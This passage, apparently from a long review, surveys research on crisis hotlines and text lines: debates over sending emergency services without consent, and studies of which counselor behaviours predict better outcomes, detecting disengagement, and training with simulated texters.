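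The decision to call emergency services also depends on who answers. In 2007, one Lifeline center sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. This seventeenfold difference suggests the centers had different thresholds, though some may also have had more callers in danger. Counselors in the CrisisCrowd survey estimated the rate of police intervention without consent at below 1% on average, but some felt it happened too readily at their centers.

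### The case for sending help without consent

*Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention…* (2024) explains the Lifeline's reasons for intervening. People who are close to suicide usually remain ambivalent, and contacting a suicide prevention service is a sign that part of them wants to live. Severe distress also narrows thinking, so they may see no other way to end the pain. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs can impair judgment further. On this view, a person who refuses help during a crisis may not be expressing what they would want a week later.

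The argument from ambivalence is weaker for Crisis Text Line, where most texters write about something other than suicide. It also supports persuasion at least as much as force, since an ambivalent person may well agree to a safety plan. The argument is strongest when an attempt is under way and the person may soon be unable to answer.

In a study by Mishara and colleagues that Drapeau describes, observers listened to calls at American crisis centers in 2003 and 2004, before the Lifeline network had firm rules on calling emergency services. Counselors sent emergency services in only 6 of 33 suicide attempts in progress. In eight cases the caller changed their mind, but in ten the counselor took no steps towards a rescue. The findings led the Lifeline to write guidelines for helping callers at imminent risk.

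By 2012, the response was very different. Gould and colleagues studied eight Lifeline centers and found that emergency services were sent in 77% of attempts in progress, more often without the caller's cooperation than with it. The Lifeline's definition of "without consent" includes both people who refuse and people who are medically unable to agree. The published rates don't separate the two groups, though few critics would want a counselor to wait for permission from someone who has lost consciousness.

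Drapeau's account of both studies describes what counselors did but doesn't report whether the callers survived. The Lifeline itself acknowledges that a police response is of questionable value for preventing suicide.

### The case against

In much of the United States, calling 911 about a suicidal person brings armed officers. *911 Fails People in Mental Health Crises* (Herman and Gorenstein, 2026) reports that police are more likely to use force on mental health calls than on any other kind of 911 call. *The Fatal Flaw of 911* (Thompson, 2026) covers a book arguing that violent confrontations will remain a risk as long as 911 sends police by default. Both concern 911 calls in general, including those from relatives or strangers, so they don't show how often a dispatch requested by a crisis line turns violent.

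The Lifeline accepts much of this criticism. Its counselors must learn in training that police encounters can end in injury or death, and that Black and Indigenous people, other people of color, LGBTQ people and disabled people face particular dangers. The training also covers less visible harms. A police car outside can reveal a crisis to an abusive partner, or to parents who don't know that their child is gay. An ambulance and a hospital stay can leave a large bill for someone whose crisis was already partly about money.

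Mistakes in judging risk add to the harm. KFF Health News reports that a local hotline in Indiana told the sheriff's office that a woman named Isbell was thinking of suicide. Two officers came and found her sitting on her back porch. The officers reported that she admitted to several suicidal thoughts, but Isbell maintains that she was never actively suicidal. The disagreement is partly about the difference between having such thoughts and planning to act on them, which the counselor's questions should establish.

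Critics also argue that the threat of police keeps people from seeking help or speaking honestly. In a 2023 Pew poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring law enforcement and 40% that they would be forced to go to a hospital. The figures Drapeau quotes don't show how many people avoided seeking help or hid a plan because of these worries. But the harm could be large even if only a few did, because every step from the first question onwards depends on an honest answer.

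Trans Lifeline's campaign page, *Safe Hotlines for Crisis Callers*, goes further and claims that interventions without consent increase suicidality and that dozens a year are fatal. The first claim is hard to establish because counselors send police to people who are already in more danger than other callers. A fair test would compare people at similar risk who did and did not get a police visit. The seventeenfold difference between centers might allow this comparison if the centers recorded risk in the same way.

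### What 988 has changed and what critics still want

The network's latest published version of the 988 policy dates from June 2024, and its next review was due in May 2026. It requires centers to look for alternatives to 911 and to seek formal agreements with any local mobile crisis teams, which send mental health workers to the person. Centers must also confirm that the emergency services they requested reached the person. As a last resort, they must still send help without the person's consent.

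Some critics see intervention without consent as the central problem. Stohlmann-Rainey, who wrote a guide to using 988, told Mad in America that the revised policy still rested on the assumption "that force is needed". Trans Lifeline calls for an end to all interventions without consent and more money for care that people agree to.

Call BlackLine, a phone line for Black people and other people of color, never calls the police, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Learning from grassroots responses*. In an acute crisis, its operators try to connect the caller with a mobile crisis team, where one exists. Where there is no such team, a caller who has already attempted suicide and refuses an ambulance may get no help in person.

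Services could at least be clearer about what leads to a dispatch. One respondent to a survey described by Mad in America had not known whether a particular remark would cause hotline staff to call the police. Crisis Text Line now states in its privacy policy that saying "I'm feeling suicidal" does not necessarily lead to a call, and that a texter's intent, ability, timing and willingness to plan for safety all matter. Few people will read a privacy policy in the middle of a crisis, but a counselor could give the same explanation in two sentences before asking about a plan. That might reassure most texters, but it would also show a few what to leave out to avoid a dispatch. A service could find out which effect is larger by having only some counselors give the explanation.

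## Guiding the conversation towards a calmer state

Most texters are not at imminent risk, and questions about suicide take up only a small part of their conversations. The counselor uses the rest to pursue a general aim, which *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) describes as guiding the texter towards a calmer state. Counselors learn techniques for this in training, but until text services opened, the evidence for those techniques came mostly from small studies. A text service can compare thousands of conversations that ended well with thousands that didn't, though it is much harder to tell whether the counselor's words caused the better outcomes.

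### What more successful counselors do differently

Althoff and colleagues made the largest such comparison up to 2016. Their data covered 80,885 conversations with 408 counselors between November 2013 and November 2014. After each conversation, the service asked the texter, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" The researchers used only the 15,555 conversations with an answer, about a fifth of the total, and counted only "better" as a success. Of the texters with family problems, 71% felt better, compared with 57% of those who wrote about suicide.

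The team compared counselors instead of single conversations, because even a very good counselor sometimes fails to help. They started with the 113 counselors who had more than 15 survey answers from conversations of at least 30 messages. The 40 most successful had success rates between 66% and 86%, and the 40 least successful between 42% and 59%. Both groups worked similar shifts and dealt with a similar mix of subjects, and the more successful counselors did better on every subject.

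To see whether counselors adapt to the texter, Althoff and colleagues divided each conversation into five equal parts. For each part, they measured how much the counselors' vocabulary differed between conversations that ended well and those that ended badly. The difference was small in the first fifth and then grew, much more so among the more successful counselors. The researchers conclude that these counselors notice when a conversation is going badly and change their approach. The measure can't show that the change helped, since those conversations still ended badly.

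Counselors also differed in how they handled vague messages. Texters usually give their first real account of the problem when the counselor asks what is going on. The shorter this account was, the less likely they were to feel better afterwards. When the account was short, all counselors wrote more than the texter, but the difference was larger for successful counselors. The researchers grouped accounts with similar wording so they could compare replies to nearly the same situation. Of 12,770 accounts, 4,829 fell into 589 groups.

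| Counselor's reply to the texter's account | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Includes a check question | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Asks about suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks the texter for sharing | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Includes a hedge, such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Expresses surprise | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Similarity to the texter's own words | 11.9% | 14.8% |

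All these differences are statistically significant except the one for surprise. A check question repeats back what the counselor has understood, without adding an opinion or advice, and often starts with "that sounds like". If a texter writes only that everything has gone wrong since Sunday, the counselor might answer, "That sounds like a rough few days. Did something happen on Sunday?" The texter can then correct a wrong guess. The more successful counselors used check questions three times as often as the others, but in only one reply in eight.

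More successful counselors used fewer stock replies, which the researchers measured by counting how many other replies in the data closely resembled each one. Among both more and less successful counselors, though, conversations that ended well had about as many stock replies as those that ended badly. The young adult texters whom LaForge and colleagues interviewed disliked replies that felt robotic or could have gone to anyone, which gives some support to the finding about successful counselors.

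To measure progress, Althoff and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes every conversation moves through five stages in a fixed order and infers from the vocabulary where each stage begins. They didn't specify what each stage was about, but the stages the model found closely matched the counselors' training: introductions, introducing the problem, exploring it, problem-solving and wrapping up. Typical words in the problem-solving stage were "music", "writing" and "hobbies". In conversations of 40 to 60 messages, the more successful counselors learned what the problem was sooner and spent more of the conversation on solutions.

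The researchers wondered whether the more successful counselors had more control over the conversation. People with more power tend to copy the other person's small words, such as articles and prepositions, less often. The more successful counselors did copy texters less, with a score of 0.029 compared with 0.032 for the less successful counselors, but this difference is too small to explain much.

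Over a conversation, texters wrote less about the past and more about the future, and their words became more positive. Both shifts were larger among those who later said they felt better. These texters also wrote more about other people and less about themselves. When a counselor used one of these kinds of language, such as words about the future, the chance that the texter would do the same in reply rose by about 4% to 5%. A counselor may therefore be able to prompt the shift, though a texter who is already recovering will probably start writing about the future without help. The final messages are a poor guide to mood, because people thank the counselor out of politeness even when they feel no better.

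Althoff and colleagues also tested how well all these features together predict whether a texter will feel better. Their model used the first 80% of a conversation. With only the counselor's habits, such as check questions, message length and progress through the stages, it had an AUC of 0.606, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the counselor's individual words raised the AUC to 0.652, and adding the texter's words raised it to 0.708. What counselors do is only modestly related to the outcome, and much depends on who is writing to them.

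### Moving forwards and looking back

A counselor has to move the conversation towards a plan while showing the texter that they have been heard. Pushing too much towards a plan can feel rushed, but spending too much time showing that you have listened can leave the texter going over the same troubles. *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) presents a way to measure this balance in more than 1.5 million Crisis Text Line conversations.

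Their method relies on how predictable the neighboring messages are. When a counselor's message contains "confided to anyone", the texter usually mentions a person in reply, such as a sister or a friend, but the question could have followed almost any kind of problem. This phrase moves the conversation forwards. "Sounds frustrating" refers back to what the texter has said. It nearly always follows an account of something frustrating, such as being ignored or judged, but the texter could write almost anything next.

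The program scores each phrase in four steps:

1. It collects the texters' messages that came just before the phrase and those that came just after it.
2. It converts each message into 25 numbers, chosen so that messages about similar things get similar numbers even when they share no words.
3. It finds the center of the replies and calculates their average distance from it, which is the forwards-range. It does the same for the earlier messages to get the backwards-range.
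4. It subtracts one from the other:

orientation = backwards-range − forwards-range

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the replies to "confided to anyone" lie 0.5 from their center on average, and the messages before it lie 0.8 from theirs. The orientation is then 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, and a positive score means the phrase moves the conversation forwards. If the two distances were swapped, as they might be for "sounds frustrating", the score would be −0.3.

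A sentence's score is a weighted average of its phrases' scores. Each message gets two scores, one for its most forward-moving sentence and one for its most backward-looking sentence, because counselors often combine the two. They might write, "That sounds frustrating. Have you confided to anyone about it?" Among messages with more than one sentence, 52% had a sentence of each kind.

Justine Zhang, who had completed the service's training, labeled 400 sentences by hand to check the scores. Sentences that reflected the texter's feelings, such as "It can be overwhelming to go through that on your own," tended to score as looking back, while those about problem-solving, such as "What do you usually do to help you feel calmer?", tended to score as moving forwards. About two-thirds of all sentences were backward-looking. Counselors' messages became more forward-moving as conversations went on,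 as the service trains them to do. When a texter might be suicidal, counselors started with more forward-moving messages because they had to ask about the risk straight away.

The researchers then related the scores to outcomes in 234,433 conversations. Texters answered a survey for 26% of these, and 89% of the respondents called the conversation helpful. In helpful conversations, counselors looked back more and pushed forwards less. Counselors made weaker forward moves in both the shortest conversations and the longest, which may have stalled. They also looked back less in longer conversations. Staff at the service suggested that texters who feel unheard keep returning to the same concerns.

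This doesn't necessarily conflict with Althoff and colleagues' finding that successful counselors spend more time on solutions, because the two measures are different. A counselor who tells a texter "Those are great ways to improve the relationship" is both solving a problem and looking back at the texter's own ideas. The outcomes differ too, since a texter can find a conversation helpful without feeling better at the end. Together, the results fit a counselor who gets to solutions fairly early and builds them from what the texter has already said, but neither study tested that combination.

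Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil excluded every conversation in which the counselor carried out a risk assessment, so their result doesn't show that counselors should avoid direct questions when a texter may be in danger.

### Why a good outcome may not be the counselor's doing

Two equally good counselors can have different success rates if one talks to more people with harder problems. Suppose that 80% of texters with easier problems feel better after a conversation and 50% of those with harder problems do, whichever counselor they get. A counselor who talks to 80 people with easier problems and 20 with harder ones will have a success rate of 74%, while one who talks to 20 with easier problems and 80 with harder ones will have a rate of 56%. That gap of 18 percentage points is about as large as the one between Althoff and colleagues' two groups in the matched situations (71% and 52%).

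Easier texters may also change how the counselor writes. Counselors say "you're welcome" after a texter thanks them, and grateful texters give good ratings, so the phrase will be more common in successful conversations. This is clearly no reason for counselors to say it more often. The same problem is harder to spot with praise, optimism or talk about the future, which all come more easily when the texter is doing well.

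Counselors in the 2013–14 data picked texters from a queue, which makes it more likely that some had easier cases than others. Althoff and colleagues checked for this and found little sign that successful counselors chose easier subjects. But those counselors' texters wrote slightly longer first accounts (12.1 words against 10.7), and longer accounts were associated with better outcomes. Texters with the same subject can also differ greatly in how much support they have or how willing they are to talk.

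Luck also affects counselors' measured success rates. A counselor with a true success rate of 62% and 16 survey answers, the minimum for the comparison, could score anywhere from about 38% to 86% by chance. Some of the 40 "more successful" counselors may have happened to get texters who were easier to help, in which case those texters would be the reason their conversations were cheerful or well organized.

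### What near-random assignment can fix

Once Crisis Text Line's software took over the queue, counselors could choose their shifts but not their texters. Within a shift, who gets which texter is more or less random, apart from the effect of the priority flag. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, used this to separate the counselor's influence from the texter's. The observed difference between two counselors has two parts:

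observed gap = effect of the counselors' differing styles on the same texters + effect of having different texters

Random assignment makes the last term average out to zero, but only within a shift. In this data, 28% of morning conversations involved suicidal thoughts, compared with 22% in the afternoon. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 75% of conversations reached a proper close, compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m. The researchers therefore compared each counselor only with others who worked in the same three-month period, day of the week and six-hour block.

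To deal with the "you're welcome" problem, the researchers measured each counselor's habits in their even-numbered conversations and the outcomes in their odd-numbered ones. A grateful texter can still make a counselor sound cheerful in one conversation, but that cheerfulness is no longer compared with the rating from the same conversation.

The study covered 4,861 counselors who had each held at least 80 conversations. It measured whether texters rated the conversation helpful and whether the conversation reached a proper close or ended in disengagement. Several well-known associations disappeared under the study's controls. Conversations with a more positive tone got better ratings, but counselors who tended to be positive did not once the controls were applied. Conversations that reached a proper close were longer, averaging 28 messages compared with 20 for those that ended in disengagement,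 but mostly because texters who leave early cut the conversation short.

Writing longer messages and using words similar to the texter's still predicted better ratings. The first result agrees with Althoff and colleagues, but the second contradicts their finding that successful counselors echoed the texter less. One possible reason is that Althoff and colleagues looked only at the first reply to the texter's account, where close repetition may sound like parroting, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over the whole conversation. The studies also asked texters different questions afterwards, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

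The effects were small. A model using counselors' past habits correctly predicted which of two counselors on the same shift would get better ratings 56.6% of the time. For proper closes, it was right 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers also simulated giving all the conversations in a shift to the top-ranked quarter of counselors. Ratings improved in 74% of the 55 shifts they could study, but the simulation did not account for the strain of the extra work.

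Some counselors do seem to get consistently better outcomes than others. In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) looked at counselors' first 50 conversations and found a correlation of 0.45 between outcomes in the odd- and even-numbered ones. If the differences between counselors were only luck, the correlation would be about zero.

Even random assignment can't show what to teach counselors. It makes the texters comparable, but counselors who write long messages may also be more eloquent, patient or experienced. A service could reasonably send more texters to these counselors, but it would learn much less about whether telling the others to write more would help. Zhang and colleagues warn that such advice might have no effect. Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's result has the same limit. They also split each counselor's conversations, and counselors who tended to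 look back still got better ratings (a difference of 0.30 standard deviations), but this doesn't show that learning to look back more would improve a counselor's ratings.

### Training trials and the Dutch 113 chats

The direct way to find out whether a technique works is to train some counselors in it and compare the results. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved by Training* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomized trial by Gould and colleagues on an American phone helpline. Callers whose counselor had taken a suicide intervention course became less suicidal and less hopeless than callers whose counselor had not. The trial tested the whole course, so it can't show which part worked.

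Janssen and colleagues ran a trial at the Dutch helpline 113, where visitors rate nine risk factors before and after a chat. They trained counselors in motivational interviewing, a style in which the counselor draws out the person's own reasons for change. The trial compared the same counselors' chats before and after two workshops, which took about seven hours in total. Among 756 visitors, the urge to kill themselves fell by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale during a chat, and the training made no measurable difference to that drop (0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.30).

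The counselors had learned the techniques of motivational interviewing, since 93% of their responses fitted the method. But visitors voiced far fewer reasons for change than the method aims for. The trial is therefore evidence against short training in motivational interviewing, and weaker evidence about what experienced counselors could achieve with it. The trial also wasn't randomized, because all the chats in the usual style came first.

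In *The Most Effective Interventions for Classification Model Development to Predict Chat Outcomes*, Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) later tried to learn from 113's chats which messages matter. They used chats with 6,903 people who had answered the same nine questions before and after. Because the questionnaire records how people felt at the start, it measures change better than a single question at the end. The researchers labeled a chat as improved if the total risk score had fallen, and trained a model to predict the label from the messages. The model was right 68% of the time on 903 new chats, compared with about half the time for guessing.

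The team then looked for the counselor messages that most influenced the model. They used the weight the model gave each message and removed messages one at a time to see how the prediction changed. They did this only for chats the model had classified correctly and with confidence. Two psychologists from the helpline read the influential messages and described what the counselor was doing.

In chats that improved, counselors often praised the person ("You're amazing for taking this on right away") or worked out practical steps that fitted the person's situation. They also asked open questions and respected the person's choices, but less often. In the influential messages from chats that did not improve, counselors often ended the chat early and referred the person elsewhere. In others, they apologized for slow replies on a busy night or pasted in standard lists of coping tips and websites.

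These results agree with Althoff and colleagues on thanking texters, avoiding stock replies and getting to solutions, but they are open to the same objection. A counselor can praise someone for "taking this on" only after the person agrees to do something. A chat that ends early because the person is unsafe was going badly before the counselor wrote the closing message. Salmi and colleagues acknowledge that some influential messages may result from earlier success, such as when counselors thanked people for compliments. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they did not compare counselors within shifts or use separate conversations to measure habits and outcomes.

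The apologies for delay may be the most useful clue for a service, because a counselor handling several chats at once will answer more slowly and has more reason to paste in a list. Teaching that counselor to sound warmer would not reduce the workload that causes both problems.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMPATH*, examined the texter's next message after each counselor message in 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief with texters who identified as Black. A language model labeled the emotion in each message, and the researchers converted the labels into a distress score. On average, distress fell after the counselor gave information, made a suggestion or offered reassurance, and fell slightly after the counselor reflected the texter's feelings. It rose slightly after questions and restatements.

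That doesn't make questions harmful. A good question invites the texter to describe something painful, and Gong and colleagues warn against judging it by the next message. Falls in measured distress can also be misleading, because the scoring treats gratitude as low distress. A texter who replies "thank you" to a link will seem calmer whether or not they are. The model also made mistakes with African American English, in one case labeling a message about loneliness as hopeful.

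In these conversations, about a fifth of texters calmed down early, about a fifth were still highly distressed at the end, and the rest improved gradually or late. A counselor may therefore be doing nothing wrong if a texter is still upset halfway through.

### How strong the evidence is for each move

In the table, "moderate" means the association held when researchers measured counselors' habits and their outcomes in separate conversations. "Weak" means the association could exist because some texters were easier to help, and "mixed" means studies disagree. No study has randomly assigned counselors to use any of these moves.

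| Move | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Writing fuller messages | More successful counselors did so (Althoff and colleagues); still predicted better ratings within the same shifts (Zhang and colleagues) | Moderate |
| Looking back at what the texter said | Counselors who did this more got better ratings (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil); excludes conversations with a risk assessment | Moderate |
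| Thanking and praising the texter | More common among successful counselors (Althoff and colleagues) and in chats that improved (Salmi and colleagues) | Weak, but consistent |
| Varied replies instead of stock ones | Same two studies; texters also say they dislike generic replies (LaForge and colleagues) | Weak, but consistent |
| Checking what a vague message means | Three times as common among successful counselors (Althoff and colleagues); distress rose slightly after questions and restatements (Gong and colleagues) | Weak |
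| Adapting when a conversation goes badly | Successful counselors' language changed more (Althoff and colleagues) | Weak |
| Turning attention to the future and to other people | Texters who felt better did this more, and counselors could prompt it slightly (Althoff and colleagues) | Weak |
| Moving early to solutions | Successful counselors did so (Althoff and colleagues), and practical steps were common in chats that improved (Salmi and colleagues); helpful conversations pushed forwards less (Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil) | Mixed |
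| Echoing the texter's words | Less common among successful counselors (Althoff and colleagues); predicted better ratings within shifts (Zhang and colleagues) | Mixed |
| Keeping a positive tone | The link with ratings disappeared in fair comparisons (Zhang and colleagues) | None found |

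## Noticing when a conversation is failing and training counselors to recover

A texter can disengage halfway through a conversation even when the counselor uses all of these moves. The classifiers that order the queue can't detect this because they read only the opening messages.

### Why an opening score goes out of date

Some texters take a long time to mention suicide. Xu, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Network-based prediction of the disclosure of ideation about self-harm and suicide*, studied 29,152 sessions from 2020 at Open Up, the Hong Kong text service. Texters openly mentioned thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 4,583 of them. In 1,168 of those, about a quarter, they sent at least ten messages first.

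A drop in a texter's mood during the first half of a session is normal. In *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 label every texter message in 6,207 first-time Open Up sessions as positive, neutral or negative. They then divided each session into fifths and used a statistical model to group sessions by how mood changed. The texter's mood dipped and then recovered in 63% of sessions, improved steadily in 19%, and got worse in 18%.

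The texter left without warning in 28.6% of these sessions. The odds of this were nearly ten times higher in the group that got worse than in the group that dipped and recovered. The method may produce part of this difference, since a texter who leaves at the bottom of a dip has no chance to recover. *Applying Natural Language Processing to Understand Disengagement In Text-Based Crisis Interventions* (Rodriguez-Brazzarola, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) found that slow responses and short messages from the texter predict disengagement at Crisis Text Line, though the abstract gives no figures.

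### Finding the moments when a reply matters most

*Hanging in the Balance* presents a way to find "pivotal" moments, when the counselor's next reply could change how the conversation ends. The idea comes from economic research on suspense. A chess game is suspenseful when the next move could decide who wins, and a spectator can feel this before the move is made.

The method uses two models, both trained on Crisis Text Line conversations from 2015 to 2020. The forecaster estimates how likely the texter is to disengage. It was trained on 5,000 conversations. In half of them the texter disengaged, and in the other half the texter rated the counselor as helpful. The researchers paired conversations of the same length and cut the last three messages, so that the forecaster couldn't rely on closing phrases such as "haven't heard from you". The simulator is a language model trained on another 10,000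 conversations to write replies like a counselor's.

The program then scores each moment in four steps:

1. The texter sends a message.
2. The simulator writes ten replies that a counselor might send.
3. The forecaster estimates the chance of disengagement after each reply.
4. The program calculates how much the ten estimates vary:

pivotal score = variance of P(disengagement | conversation so far, possible reply)

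As an invented example, suppose a model estimates a texter's chance of leaving after each of five possible replies. If the estimates are 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 80%, the variance is 0.052, so the choice of reply matters a great deal. If the estimates for a second texter are 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72%, the variance is only 0.0002. The second texter is more likely to leave, but the model predicts that all five replies will have about the same effect.

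The forecaster was right 73% of the time. Half of the conversations ended in disengagement, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Nobody had labeled pivotal moments in advance, so the researchers checked the scores indirectly by comparing the highest-scoring tenth of moments with the lowest-scoring tenth in 1,000 further conversations.

Counselors took 102 seconds on average to reply at the most pivotal moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal. Their replies weren't longer at the pivotal moments, which suggests that they were thinking harder. They may have spent some of the extra time reading, since a texter who describes a trauma probably writes more than one who says thanks. Reply times did not differ significantly between moments that scored high and low on a simpler measure, based only on how varied the possible replies were. "What is your name?" would score high on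 that measure because it has many possible answers, though few would change the outcome.

One of the researchers also picked the more pivotal moment in each of 20 pairs, and their choices matched the program's in 16. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny and the judge was not independent.

The forecast changed more after counselors' replies at pivotal moments, improving about as often as it worsened. It tended to improve at these moments in conversations that ended well and to worsen in those that ended in disengagement. This doesn't show that the replies caused the different outcomes. The researchers measured each change after the texter had answered, so it also reflects the texter's own message. A forecaster that is better than chance will also tend to move towards the true outcome, and its forecast can change most when its estimates vary widely.

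The most useful result for training may be what texters wrote just before a pivotal moment. They often said they didn't know what to do, asked for advice or disclosed something important. Messages that offered thanks, background information or plans to see a doctor tended to score low, as did signs of resignation late in a conversation, such as "I already tried everything, okay?"

The forecaster predicts only whether the texter will leave, so a low score doesn't mean that the texter is safe. One low-scoring message, paraphrased for privacy, read "I've been planning to do this for at least a week," which may well refer to suicide. A service would need a separate check for danger.

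### Following the texter's mood

Crisis Text Line's researchers have tried to measure whether texters grow calmer. Tripodi, Buda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing effective de-escalation of crisis conversations using transformer-based models and trend statistics*, built a model that scores each message from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). An older tool based on a word list gave both "I feel like nobody really cares about me" and "I feel like everyone really cares about me" a score of 0.85. The new model gave the first sentence 0.34 and the second 0.63.

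The researchers tested the model on 385 Reddit messages that large groups of people had rated. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the average human ratings, compared with 0.52 for the word-list tool. They had not yet tested it against human ratings of real crisis messages.

They then used it on 83,779 conversations with acutely suicidal texters. Mood was more likely to rise steadily in the 59,400 that ended with a safety plan than in the 24,379 that led to an emergency response. Fewer than 1% of the conversations showed a significant downward trend, but nearly all of those led to an emergency response. A steady fall would therefore rarely be a false alarm, but it would catch at most about 3% of the emergencies. Some texters' mood may have fallen because they learned that help was coming against their wishes.

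Gong and colleagues used finer categories in their Empath study of 2,478 grief conversations with Black texters. Social work researchers read 100 of the conversations, which took place between December 2016 and October 2023, and listed emotions including numbness, longing and hope. Two of the researchers labeled each conversation and settled disagreements by discussion. The computer scientists used 37 of these labels and tested several models on the 493 labeled messages.

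All the models had to run on the team's own machines to protect texters' privacy. The table shows how often the chosen model, a small version of Llama, agreed with the human label.

| Level of detail | Llama model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 37 emotions | 37% | 3.5% |
| 14 groups | 65% | 21% |
| 7 groups | 67% | 27% |
| Positive, neutral or negative | 84% | 58% |

The model is therefore much better at distinguishing good moods from bad than at distinguishing hopelessness from worthlessness. Gong and colleagues argue that its wrong labels are usually close in meaning to the right ones, citing a similarity score of 0.97. This is weak support because random guesses scored 0.95 on the same measure.

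The accuracy figures also come from a test that gave the model one message at a time. The main analysis included the five previous messages as well, which made the model's labels slightly less accurate but more consistent from one message to the next. The added context may make moods look more lasting than they are, because a sad message may make the model more likely to label the next one sad.

In the main analysis, 91% of texters began in a negative mood and 71% ended in a positive one, though the 71% probably includes some polite thanks. After a negative message, the texter's next message was also negative 84% of the time. If that rate holds at every step, two more negative messages will follow a negative one about 70% of the time (0.84 × 0.84). An alert that went off after three negative messages in a row would go off in most conversations, including those that end well.

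### What counselors learn from experience

Counselors seldom find out how a texter felt afterwards, so it's not obvious that they learn much from practice. In *Finding Your Voice*, Zhang, Filbin and colleagues (2019) followed 3,475 Crisis Text Line counselors who had each held at least 120 conversations. The researchers first checked whether a program could tell a counselor's first 20 conversations from the same person's 100th to 120th. It was right 86% of the time using the counselor's messages but only 57% of the time using the texter's, so the change came mostly from the counselors and not from a different mix of texters.

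To find out what had changed, the researchers built a simple model of each counselor's word use from 2,000 words of their messages. They then measured how poorly it predicted the words in the counselor's other conversations from the same period. A poor prediction means the counselor varies their language from one texter to the next. Testing a counselor's conversations against a colleague's model shows how distinctive the counselor's language is.

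As counselors gained experience, 58% varied their language more between conversations, only modestly above the 50% expected by chance, and 73% wrote less like their colleagues. Most of the added variety came in the middle of the conversation, where counselors explore the problem and look for solutions. Goodbyes became slightly more uniform, perhaps because counselors settled into a routine.

Experienced counselors used fewer words from the training material, such as "elaborate" and "prompted". They used more specific words, such as "therapist" and "meditation", and more casual ones, such as "hey" and "gotcha". Both changes leveled off over time.

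Among experienced counselors, the third with the most varied language got helpful ratings 89% of the time, compared with 86% for the third with the least varied. Variety in one period also predicted ratings in the next, so the gap can't be due entirely to some counselors happening to get easier texters in a single period. The gap is small, though, and Zhang and colleagues caution that straying from the training could also be harmful.

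In their 2026 study of downturns, Nguyen and colleagues examined whether counselors get better by comparing the first 50 and latest 50 conversations of Crisis Text Line counselors who had at least 125. A language model rated how well each conversation ended, from 1 to 5, and agreed with human judges 94% of the time. Counselors improved on average, but 36% did not improve. Some may have started with high scores and had little room to rise.

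The researchers then tried to predict which counselors would improve, using only the first 50 conversations. They defined a downturn as the point in a conversation that ended badly where the forecast risk of disengagement rose most after a counselor's reply. For example, if the risk was 35% before the reply and 60% once the texter had answered, the rise would be 25 percentage points. Neither the counselor nor the texter sees these forecasts, so the counselor may never know that a downturn happened.

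For each downturn, the program found a later moment when a texter wrote something similar. A language model then summarized how the counselor's response had changed. The researchers trained the model to focus on the changes that best separated counselors who improved from those who didn't, and to ignore trivial ones, such as saying "hi" instead of "hello".

In one paraphrased example, a texter wrote about wanting to die. The counselor called them brave for being open and asked for their first name, and the texter later left the conversation. In a similar conversation much later, the same counselor offered support and asked what had happened recently to make the texter feel this way. This counselor improved, but another became more questioning and distant over time and did not improve.

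The test used 1,488 counselors from the quarter who improved most and the quarter who improved least, paired by how well they performed at the start. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time taken to reach 50 conversations | 47.0% |
| Variety of language | 54.6% |
| All early messages | 56.9% |
| Messages at downturns only | 60.3% |
| How responses changed after downturns | 61.9% |

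Most of the gain came from looking at downturns, and the elaborate summaries added less than two percentage points. The final test included about 300 counselors, so the 61.9% has a margin of error of roughly five or six points. The full method did beat using all messages from failed conversations when the researchers repeated the training.

The task was also easier than a real one because it left out the middle half of counselors. A service that used these predictions to decide who gets extra coaching would overlook many people who needed it. Nguyen and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration and want it tested on different groups of counselors before anyone relies on it. The work also covers only volunteers who stayed long enough to hold 125 conversations, so it can't help those who struggle early and quit.

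### Practicing with simulated texters

Simulation lets new counselors make mistakes without hurting anyone and get feedback immediately. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the CARE training program with 94 novices in a 75-minute online session (*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*). Everyone practiced by text with simulated patients, such as a veteran trying to reconnect with his children. Half of them, chosen at random, also received automated feedback that pointed out strengths and weaknesses in their replies, explained what each reply should have aimed for and suggested another wording.

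The researchers compared conversations with simulated patients before and after the practice. The table gives the changes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Skill | Practice with feedback | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reflections and questions | Improved by 0.32 to 0.39 | No significant change |
| Empathy | Rose by 0.23 (not significant) | Fell by 0.52 |
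| Making suggestions | Fell by 0.28 (not significant) | Fell by 0.39 |

The fall in empathy was a problem, but the fall in suggestions was an improvement because novices tend to offer solutions too soon. Louie and colleagues think both came from how the simulated patients behaved. The patients resisted suggestions, so trainees made fewer. They also responded in much the same way to warm and cold replies. Practice with such unrealistic texters can teach bad habits, and trainees who had no feedback gradually stopped making the effort to be warm.

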